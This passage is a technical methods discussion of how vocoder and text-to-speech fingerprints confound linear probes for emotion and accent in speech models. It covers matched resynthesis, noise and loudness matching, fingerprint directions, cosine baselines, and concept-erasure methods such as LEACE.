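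Nobody seems to have published a leave-one-system-out test of a probe for emotion, accent or a similar property. The available results are for detectors of generated speech. The small detector in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* had an EER of 0.021% on the seven systems it was trained on. When the researchers left each system out of training in turn, its EER ranged from 0.014% for CosyVoice to 6.7% for MeloTTS, with a mean of 2.9%. Each test used thousands of clips, but there were only seven systems. If these were a random sample of all systems, the 95% interval for the mean would be about 0.5% to 5.3%. A researcher with four systems will be even less able to predict the error on a fifth, however many clips she generates.

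Rai, Kumar J and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of mixing directly in *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection*. They trained a small neural network to tell natural from generated speech in Indian languages, using time-averaged features from a frozen Whisper encoder. They drew the generated training clips from one to four systems, keeping the total number of clips the same, and tested the network on two systems not used in training, XTTS v2 and FreeVC. The network recognised 8% of the clips from these two systems as generated when trained on a version of F5-TTS alone, and 51% when trained on all four systems. It classified about 99% of natural clips correctly in both cases, so the improvement did not come from a general shift towards labelling speech as generated.

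In Rai and colleagues' results, the choice of training systems mattered at least as much as the number, although they conclude that diversity is the main way to improve generalisation. OmniVoice alone gave 29%, and OmniVoice with Indic VITS gave 49%, nearly as much as all four systems. F5-TTS was the worst of the four to train on. Rai and colleagues argue that the best training systems are those whose average embeddings lie closest to the outside systems. OmniVoice fits this account, but F5-TTS does not, because it was the second closest. Four systems are too few to establish the rule.

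Their results also show why related systems should be held out together. A network trained on F5-TTS recognised 81% of OmniVoice clips but at most 6% of those from Indic VITS or a system from Meta. Networks trained on either Indic VITS or the Meta system recognised 57% to 58% of the other's clips and almost none from F5-TTS or OmniVoice. Holding out OmniVoice while training on F5-TTS is therefore a fairly easy test. When trained on two different mixtures of three of these systems, the network recognised 64% to 65% of clips from the fourth but only 43% to 46% from the outside systems. The outside clips came from another dataset, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a leave-one-system-out test within a researcher's own collection can overestimate how well a probe will do elsewhere.

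It makes sense to group systems by their vocoder or codec decoder, because its design determines the frequencies of some of the traces. *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening* derives these frequencies for decoders that predict a short spectrum for each frame, convert it to sound with an inverse Fourier transform, and overlap frames spaced $H$ samples apart. Any part of the predicted spectrum that stays constant produces the same short waveform every $H$ samples, which puts energy at multiples of $F_s/H$, where $F_s$ is the output rate in samples per second. CosyVoice 2 has $F_s = 24{,}000$ and $H = 4$, so the formula predicts a tone at 6,000 Hz, and the average spectrum of 200 of its recordings has a narrow peak there.

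Two text-to-speech systems with the same decoder could produce a tone at the same frequency, even if different models set the timing and pitch of their words. If one is in the training set and the other is held out, the probe has already been trained on one of the held-out system's traces. The researcher should therefore hold out together all the systems that use a given vocoder or codec. The same applies to systems that learned emotion from the same recordings, since they may express it similarly.

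### Matched resynthesis

The researcher can pass every clip through the same vocoder instead of averaging over several. In *matched resynthesis*, she takes natural recordings of both classes, computes a spectrogram from each, and rebuilds the waveforms with one vocoder. She can also encode and decode all the recordings with one codec. Either way, the angry and neutral clips both carry traces of the same system.

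The technique comes from anti-spoofing, where it is used to produce generated speech with less effort. Wang and Yamagishi (2022), in *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created*, point out that more than ten organisations spent six months building the ASVspoof 2019 data. They took the 2,580 natural clips from its training set and made four copies of each, one per vocoder. A copy has almost the same duration and tempo as its original, so a detector can't use the length of the silences to separate the classes. They then trained one detector on the original generated clips and another on the vocoder copies, both with the same natural clips. The table gives the EER in per cent.

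| Test data | Trained on the original generated clips | Trained on vocoder copies |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 2.98 | 4.36 |
| The same, with silence trimmed at both ends | 15.56 | 9.52 |
| ASVspoof 2021 logical access | 7.53 | 24.39 |
| Its hidden subset, also trimmed | 28.80 | 21.43 |
| In-the-Wild | 26.65 | 19.45 |

Trimming the silence raised the first detector's EER by 13 points on the 2019 data and 21 points on the 2021 data. For the detector trained on copies, EER rose by 5 points on the 2019 data and fell slightly on the 2021 data. This is good evidence that matching the clips kept that detector from relying on silence. It did much worse than the first detector on the untrimmed 2021 data, but Wang and Yamagishi suspect that the first detector did well there by using the silences.

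Running different recordings through the same vocoder does not make them interchangeable. In *Can large-scale vocoded spoofed data improve speech spoofing countermeasure*, Wang and Yamagishi (2023) ran over 2,000 hours of celebrity speech from VoxCeleb2 through each of four vocoders. They fine-tuned one of their detectors on this material and, separately, on the ASVspoof copies, which came from the same four types of vocoder. The detector's equal error rate on WaveFake, another collection of vocoder copies, was 24.2% after fine-tuning on VoxCeleb2 and 1.3% after fine-tuning on ASVspoof. If the angry recordings come from one corpus and the neutral ones from another, resynthesis will therefore not remove the difference between them.

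*How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) applies matched resynthesis to accent. The researchers used four versions of 120 recordings of native and non-native English: one without resynthesis, and one each from the vocoder BigVGAN, the codec EnCodec and the older vocoder WORLD. They then resampled all versions to 16,000 samples a second. The same design could be used to train a probe for accent, with both native and non-native recordings passed through each of the three systems.

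The non-native recordings were noisier, so the researchers first ran speech-restoration software on every recording. Cleaning every recording is better than cleaning only the noisy group, but the software has more to repair in noisy recordings and may leave more traces there. A vocoder can cause a similar problem if it was trained mostly on calm reading and renders shouting badly. Wang and Yamagishi generally got better detectors after fine-tuning their vocoders on the recordings they meant to copy. Fine-tuning on both angry and neutral speech should help here, although nobody seems to have tested this for a probe.

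The researcher should also check that copying preserves the property. *[b] = [d]* (2026), a study of directions for speech sounds in WavLM, describes a vocoder that turns WavLM's activations back into audio. Resynthesis from unedited activations hardly changed acoustic measurements of the consonants and vowels. *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026) gives listeners' ratings of original recordings, codec copies and text-to-speech output in several English accents. The originals scored highest for accent similarity, so copying may weaken an accent somewhat.

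Some experimenters create their classes by altering recordings, such as by raising the pitch. The unaltered class must then go through the same software with the pitch setting unchanged. *ARIS* (2026), a tool for making phonetic stimuli, uses the same approach in its evaluation. The researchers scaled pitch and formants (the resonances of the vocal tract) by factors from 0.7 to 1.3, starting from each system's own unmodified resynthesis rather than the original recording.

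Resynthesis cannot equalise the vocal delivery of recorded and generated speech, because the vocoder copies the recording's timing and melody, whereas a text-to-speech system has to generate them. Generating them caused most of the loss in emotion accuracy that Ge and colleagues measured in CosyVoice 2. Training a probe on resynthesised recordings therefore avoids the problem of generated prosody, but again limits the researcher to the emotions and sentences that someone recorded.

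This limit makes resynthesis useful for diagnosing why a vector failed on natural speech. The researcher passes the natural test recordings through the vocoder that produced her training clips and scores them again. If accuracy at the old threshold recovers but the AUC stays low, constant vocoder traces had shifted the scores. If the AUC recovers too, the vector probably relies on vocoder traces that change with anger. If neither improves, the cause is probably an earlier stage of synthesis, the performance or the recording conditions. The test requires running the vocoder on its own, which open systems usually allow and commercial ones do not.

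### Converting both members of a pair

Voice conversion can put two accents into the same voice, but a converted clip and an untouched recording differ in more than accent. In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, Kato (2026) used the converter Seed-VC to imitate Japanese voice actors and compared the imitations with the actors' recordings in a speaker encoder trained on English. At a threshold set on real recordings, the encoder failed to match 32% of the imitations to the actors. Kato's control experiments suggest that the cause is a general shift in representation between natural and generated speech, rather than a loss of information about the speaker.

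The remedy is to convert both members of the pair to a third person's voice with the same system, so that the two clips share a target voice and a vocoder. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) also converts both classes, giving dysarthric utterances the voices of healthy speakers and healthy utterances the voices of dysarthric speakers. The reason is similar. In recordings of dysarthria, each impaired speaker usually contributes only one voice, so a model can confuse the voice with the disorder.

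Adding the same number of converted clips to every class can create a shortcut if the classes differ in size. *CO-VADA* (2025), a method for reducing bias in emotion recognition, converts the same number of sampled pairs for every emotion and adds the results to the original training set. Suppose a training set has 1,000 neutral and 200 angry recordings, and the researcher adds 200 converted clips of each. Half of the angry clips but only a sixth of the neutral ones would then carry conversion traces, which a probe could use as weak evidence of anger. Keeping the share of converted clips the same in every class avoids this.

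*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* warns that conversion also disturbs prosody and speaking rate, so converting both clips helps only if the system disturbs both accents in the same way. A converter trained mostly on native speech might change a non-native speaker's rhythm more than a native speaker's. The researcher can check this by measuring rate and pitch before and after conversion and comparing the average change in each class.

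Converting the accent itself is riskier, because the software then produces the property that the probe is meant to learn. The same survey describes an experiment that converted American speech into seven non-native accents while keeping each speaker's voice. Training on the converted speech improved speech recognition only for those seven accents.

### Silence, loudness, sampling rate and noise

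The audio signal is the simplest thing to match. In a balanced crossed design, signal differences that are constant within each system cancel out, but equalising them also protects against imperfect balance.

She can trim the silence at both ends of every clip with the same rule and then add back a fixed length of it. Pauses inside a sentence need more thought, because they may be part of how a person expresses anger. Angry and neutral speech also differ in loudness, and scaling every clip to the same level would erase that difference. It is better to apply one volume setting to all of a system's clips, chosen so that the average loudness of the neutral clips is the same for every system. This preserves the difference in loudness between each system's angry and neutral clips.

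A common sampling rate removes an obvious cue, but resampling can leave its own traces. To make one set of copies, Wang and Yamagishi had to convert the recordings from 16,000 to 24,000 samples a second for the vocoders, then lower the rate of the output again. Detectors trained on this set had a higher EER on all eight test sets than detectors trained on copies made at 16,000 throughout. The two sets also used different vocoders, but a further experiment with one vocoder design at both rates supported resampling as the explanation. If one class needs resampling, the other should go through the same steps.

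Every clip should also pass through the same channel and be saved in the same file format. This removes format differences but not the fingerprint, which Pizarro and colleagues could still estimate from MP3 files.

Added noise and reverberation can hide weak traces of synthesis, and noise brought generated and recorded speech closer together in the model that Labrak and colleagues studied. The researcher should choose the noise and the simulated room independently of the label, and use the same ones for both members of a matched pair. Noise added to only one class would be a shortcut, like the noise that Sahidullah and colleagues deliberately added.

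Researchers usually set the noise level relative to the speech, which can make the noise level correlate with the label. Suppose the angry clips are 6 dB louder than the neutral ones and a researcher adds noise 10 dB below the speech in each clip. The noise is then also 6 dB louder in the angry clips, so a probe can detect anger from the noise alone. She can prevent this by adding noise at the same fixed level to every clip. Noise strong enough to hide the fingerprint may also hide some of the cues to anger, so she should add the same noise to the natural recordings and refit the ceiling probe on them.

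## Measuring and removing the fingerprint in the activations

Matching the stimuli weakens the link between the anger label and the fingerprint, but traces of the fingerprint remain in the activations. The researcher can estimate the direction of these traces, compare it with her anger vector, and try to remove that direction from the activations.

### Estimating the fingerprint's direction

She needs angry and neutral clips of both generated and natural speech. Let $\mu$ be the average activation vector of each of these four groups, at the same layer as the anger vector. The fingerprint direction is

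$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(\mu_{\text{gen, angry}} - \mu_{\text{nat, angry}}) + (\mu_{\text{gen, neutral}} - \mu_{\text{nat, neutral}})\Big]$$

Anger mostly cancels because angry and neutral speech count equally on the generated and natural sides. Without that balance, the result can be meaningless. For example, if all the angry clips were generated and all the neutral ones recorded, generated minus natural would be the same vector as angry minus neutral, and their cosine would be 1 whatever the model represented. A researcher with no angry recordings can use the difference between generated and natural neutral speech, but this misses any trace of synthesis that appears only in angry speech.

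The real and generated recordings should also match in words and voice. In *What Counts as Real?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2026) paired 2,575 audiobook recordings with versions of the same sentences generated in the same speakers' voices by ten text-to-speech systems. A set like this would work well for the neutral half.

Subtracting the neutral difference from the angry one, instead of averaging them, gives

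$$(\mu_{\text{gen, angry}} - \mu_{\text{nat, angry}}) - (\mu_{\text{gen, neutral}} - \mu_{\text{nat, neutral}}) = v_{\text{gen}} - v_{\text{nat}}$$

where $v_{\text{gen}}$ and $v_{\text{nat}}$ are the anger vectors computed from generated and natural speech. Whatever changes with anger in the gap between the two kinds of speech is therefore exactly the error in the generated anger vector. It includes the system's way of performing anger as well as its artifacts. A comparison with $f$ detects this error only if it lies partly along $f$, as it would if angry speech simply contained more of the usual artifacts. A low cosine with $f$ is thus only mild reassurance.

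To get a direction for each synthesis system, she can subtract the average activation of all generated clips from that system's average, again balancing the emotions. She then computes how much of the anger vector's squared length lies in the space these directions span.

### What a cosine means

Two random directions among 4,096 activations typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, so a cosine of 0.15 may look like strong evidence of a link. But activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and any two averages computed from them tend to differ along those directions. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, two difference-of-means directions from randomly assigned labels have a typical cosine of

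$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This gives 0.016 if the standard deviation is one in every direction. If it is 20 in just ten of the directions, the typical cosine rises to 0.16. The researcher should therefore shuffle the anger labels within each system many times, recompute the vector, and see what cosines with $f$ arise by chance. Vigneaux and Cole's shuffled directions reached cosines of about 0.3 in one of their two models.

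She also needs to know how high a cosine she can realistically expect. In Kuli's experiments with Moshi, anger directions from two separate halves of the ten human speakers had a cosine of only 0.65. A cosine of 0.6 between her generated anger vector and a natural one would therefore be nearly as high as the cosine between different groups of people.

More clips do not necessarily make a direction more accurate. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026, *[b] = [d]*) computed directions in WavLM for phonetic features such as voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds that distinguishes *b* from *p*. Directions computed from 256 random examples with the feature and 256 without it had a cosine close to 1 with the direction from the full data. Using only one pair of sounds, such as *b* and *p*, lowered the cosine to around 0.5, about the same as with four random examples, even though each sound had hundreds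 of recordings. They suggest that the two sounds in a pair often differ in several features at once. Using a single synthesis system probably limits the accuracy of an anger vector in the same way, however many clips it generates.

The covariance can also make a fitted probe respond to the fingerprint even when the class differences are perpendicular. Suppose that anger changes only coordinate $c$ and the fingerprint changes only coordinate $a$, but the noise in the two has a correlation of 0.8. Linear discriminant analysis gives the anger probe weights of $(1, -0.8)$ on $c$ and $a$, to cancel the shared noise. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, note that directions that are orthogonal in the original activations may not be orthogonal after whitening, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every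 direction and no correlations.

For a probe with weights $w$, it is more useful to compute how far its score moves when only the origin of the speech changes, in units of the score's own standard deviation:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{w \cdot f}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each combination of emotion and origin. If generated and natural speech are six units apart along $a$, and angry and neutral speech are two units apart along $c$, the correlated-noise probe's output differs by 3.3 standard deviations between emotions and by 8 between origins, even though the cosine between $a$ and $c$ is zero.

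*DUET* (2026), on emotional speech synthesis, reports a cosine of 0.029 between the emotion and speaker directions in F5-TTS, and concludes that steering along the emotion direction leaves the speaker almost unchanged. Two random directions in a space of about a thousand dimensions would have a cosine of roughly that size. But the directions are probe weights, so the small cosine doesn't establish that the emotion probe is unaffected by differences between speakers.

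Nobody seems to have published a comparison of a concept direction with a fingerprint direction inside a speech language model. The closest study, by Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues, uses speech encoders. They converted natural and generated clips to breathy, creaky and ordinary voice, and measured the average change in activations separately for natural and generated speech. In HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, the two changes had high cosine similarity in every condition. In Whisper, the similarity was lower and sometimes negative, which is a concern because some speech language models use encoders modelled on Whisper.

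Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues caution that a cosine ignores the size of a change and that averaging can hide differences between speakers. Much of the agreement could also come from their converter, which resynthesises the whole clip and so leaves its own traces in the "creaky" change. Subtracting the change for ordinary voice from the change for creaky voice would cancel most of these traces.

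### Control probes and simple baselines

A probe for system identity, trained on the same clips and layer as the anger probe, measures how much of the fingerprint is available to learn. Comparing the two probes' accuracies requires rescaling both for chance. High accuracy on system identity doesn't show that the anger probe uses the fingerprint. To test that, the researcher can check whether the anger score separates generated from natural speech, or one system from another, first among only neutral clips and then among only angry ones.

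As another control, *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of how audio language models use tone of voice, replaces the encoder's weights with random ones and trains the same probe on the resulting activations. The randomized encoder has learned nothing about speech, so the probe's performance must come from the architecture, the preprocessing and the statistics of the dataset.

The simplest baseline is a logistic regression on a few acoustic measures, such as duration, loudness, average pitch, pitch range and pause length. If it separates the generated angry clips from the neutral ones as well as the anger probe does, the probe may be detecting little more than loudness. Comparing the two on natural speech, where some angry people speak quietly, would help test this.

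### Projecting the fingerprint out

The simplest way to remove the fingerprint is orthogonal projection, which subtracts from each clip its component along $f$:

$$h' = h - \frac{f \cdot h}{f \cdot f}\, f$$

Suppose the activations for angry and neutral people differ on average by two units along a direction $u$, with independent noise of standard deviation one in every direction. The best probe is right 84% of the time. If $u$ has a cosine of 0.6 with the fingerprint, projecting out the fingerprint leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$ of the separation between the classes. The noise in the remaining directions is unchanged, so accuracy falls to 79%. With a cosine of 0.9, it would fall to 67%.

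The probe in this example used only a real difference between angry and neutral people, yet removing the fingerprint still reduced its accuracy. A drop in accuracy after removal therefore does not prove that a probe relied on a shortcut. It is quite plausible that the fingerprint overlaps with real signs of anger, because angry voices can be rough, vocoders often reproduce roughness poorly, and late layers of WavLM correlate strongly with measures of roughness.

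Testing on natural speech helps distinguish overlap from a shortcut. In the earlier two-coordinate example, where every angry clip was generated and every neutral clip was natural, removing the fingerprint coordinate lowers accuracy on the training mix from 99.9% to 84% but raises it on natural speech from 50% to 84%. Overlap without a shortcut would lower accuracy on both, so an improvement on natural speech is much better evidence of a shortcut than a loss on generated speech.

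Removing a random direction is a common control, but in a space with thousands of dimensions this barely changes the anger vector. A stricter control is to remove a random direction that has the same cosine with the anger vector as $f$ does.

### Criticism of removal with probes

An older method, iterative nullspace projection, removes a probe's weight vector instead of a difference of means. It then trains a new probe on what remains and repeats until no probe succeeds. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can damage the property one wants to keep. A maximum-margin probe also gives weight to a correlated feature if that feature helps with the examples nearest the boundary, even when the unwanted concept's own features separate its classes perfectly.

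A small calculation shows the harm. Suppose the fingerprint probe has weight 1 on the fingerprint coordinate $a$ and, because anger and origin were correlated, weight 0.5 on the anger coordinate $c$. Projecting out that weight vector changes the anger coordinate to

$$c' = 0.8\,c - 0.4\,a$$

The fingerprint now affects the score of an anger probe that used only $c$, though it did not before. Generated and natural speech are six units apart along $a$, which shifts the score by 2.4 units between them, more than the 1.6 units that now separate angry from neutral speech.

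Kumar and colleagues observed such damage on text data. As the correlation between the two labels increased, the projection removed more of the useful features, until the main classifier performed at chance. They conclude that a drop in accuracy after this kind of removal is not sound evidence that a model used the concept. They extend the criticism to adversarial training, which Ge and colleagues tried for emotion. Their argument is strong against probe weights but applies less directly to a difference of means computed from balanced data, where the correlation that misleads the probe is absent.

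### Closed-form erasure

*LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, a method that needs no probe. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same average activations. The "if" direction follows from convexity. For a convex loss, a classifier's average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average score for that class. If all classes have the same average activations, a linear classifier has the same average score for each class, so always predicting that score does at least as well.

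For two classes, such as generated and natural, the method reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{f^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{f^\top \Sigma^{-1} f}\, f$$

where $f$ is now the plain difference between the generated and natural averages, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the clips. The fraction estimates how much fingerprint a clip contains, using the correlations between activations, and the formula subtracts that amount of $f$. Orthogonal projection along $f$ also makes the averages equal, but LEACE does so with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

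The choice of erasure method can matter a great deal when the model continues to run on the edited activations. *LEACE* describes removing information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a text model. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a similar method that ignores the covariance. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. A researcher using only the cruder method would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on information about parts of speech.

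The choice of projection matters less if one refits the probe. Holstege and colleagues prove that all projections that remove the same directions give identical predictions once one refits a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights. In the example with a cosine of 0.6, LEACE followed by refitting would therefore also give 79%. Their method, SPLICE, also preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen label, such as anger. This helps when the classifier is frozen or has a penalty, but it can't recover what an unpenalised probe loses.

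The guarantee holds exactly for the clips used to fit the eraser, but only approximately for new ones. It covers only linear classifiers, so a neural network, including the speech model's own later layers, may still recover the fingerprint. It also concerns averages over all clips, so the fingerprint may still be detectable within the angry clips alone or the neutral clips alone.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the last problem is unavoidable when the two labels are associated. Suppose an eraser succeeded within each emotion, so that generated and natural angry clips had the same average $m_A$, and generated and natural neutral clips the same average $m_N$. If a share $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ of the generated clips and $\pi_{\text{nat}}$ of the natural ones are angry, the overall averages for the two origins differ by

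$$(\pi_{\text{gen}} - \pi_{\text{nat}})(m_A - m_N)$$

If the shares differ, this is zero only when the angry and neutral averages are the same, in which case a linear probe can't detect anger. So with unequal shares, erasing over all clips must either destroy the linear signal for anger or leave the origin readable among clips of the same emotion.

He and colleagues tested LEACE on image embeddings with 85 pairs of facial attributes, and the erased attribute remained detectable within groups for all four models. They propose a variant that equalises the averages within each group. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the performance lost with ordinary LEACE. Applying this variant to the four groups of speech clips would make the anger vectors from generated and natural speech identical on the fitting data, so it would also remove average differences in performance. But it needs natural angry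 recordings, and nobody seems to have tried it on speech.

### Moving activations along the direction

A causal test changes the activations along a direction and measures how the sound changes. Choi and colleagues ran this test on the phonetic directions they had computed from natural recordings. In each of 3,000 utterances, they picked one speech sound and added $\lambda$ times a direction to its frames, drawing $\lambda$ at random between −5 and 5. They then resynthesised the utterance with their vocoder for WavLM's last layer and measured an acoustic property that phonetics links to the feature the direction represents.

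All eight directions changed the measurements as expected. Adding the direction for high vowels, for example, lowered the first formant, as raising the tongue does in human speech. The changes were mostly gradual and continued beyond the natural range, although adding voicing to a consonant that was already voiced had little effect. The direction for lip rounding also worked on the vowel in *see*, which has no rounded counterpart in English. A second experiment on many other languages gave nearly the same results.

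This is much stronger evidence than probe accuracy, because a direction that only tracked recording conditions would not be expected to move the right formant. It doesn't show that each direction isolates a single feature, though. The directions for nasal, voiced and sonorant consonants have positive cosines with one another, so moving along one partly moves along the others. Choi and colleagues also warn that some effects may come from the vocoder, since they used only one design.

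For the anger vector, the researcher could edit natural neutral recordings in the same way and measure pitch and loudness. The speaking rate won't change, because editing frames leaves their number the same. Listeners who don't know the intended emotion could also check the output. She should also run a detector of generated speech on the output and compare its scores with those for unedited resynthesis ($\lambda = 0$). If the scores rise with $\lambda$ along the anger vector but not along random directions of equal length, the vector probably carries some fingerprint.

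A direction can fail such a test without any synthesis fingerprint. Kuli's anger direction came from human recordings, yet it made Moshi sound more happy than angry. The surprise direction also made the model sound happy, with an average probability of 0.46 for happiness and 0.14 for surprise. The anger direction reduced the probability of neutral speech from 0.60 to 0.04, while four random directions of the same size left it between 0.53 and 0.60, so the effect was not a general result of disturbing the model.

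Kuli's explanation is that angry, happy and surprised speech differ from neutral speech in much the same way. The anger direction computed from one half of the speakers had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other half, and 0.60 with the surprise direction from the other half. The sadness direction, which steered well, was much less similar to the others. The similarity among the first three emotions explains why they are confused with one another, but not why happiness in particular dominates.

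Moshi's output is part of the problem. When Kuli passed angry recordings through the model, the output kept only 40% of their anger score, compared with 85% for happy recordings. All the scores come from an Emotion2vec classifier rather than human listeners, and Ge and colleagues found that such classifiers can misjudge generated speech. But most of the lost anger score shifted to "neutral", so a classifier bias towards "happy" is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

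Kuli also projected out the component that the emotion directions share. Removing half of it raised the anger probability from 0.18 to 0.29 and cut the happiness probability from 0.33 to 0.16, but removing all of it reduced the anger probability to 0.02. The shared component, presumably something like vocal arousal, evidently caused confusion between the emotions but also helped make speech sound angry, like the overlap in the worked example. For surprise, even partial removal worsened the results. Kuli did not test a direction computed as angry minus happy, instead of angry minus neutral, which would cancel whatever those two emotions share.
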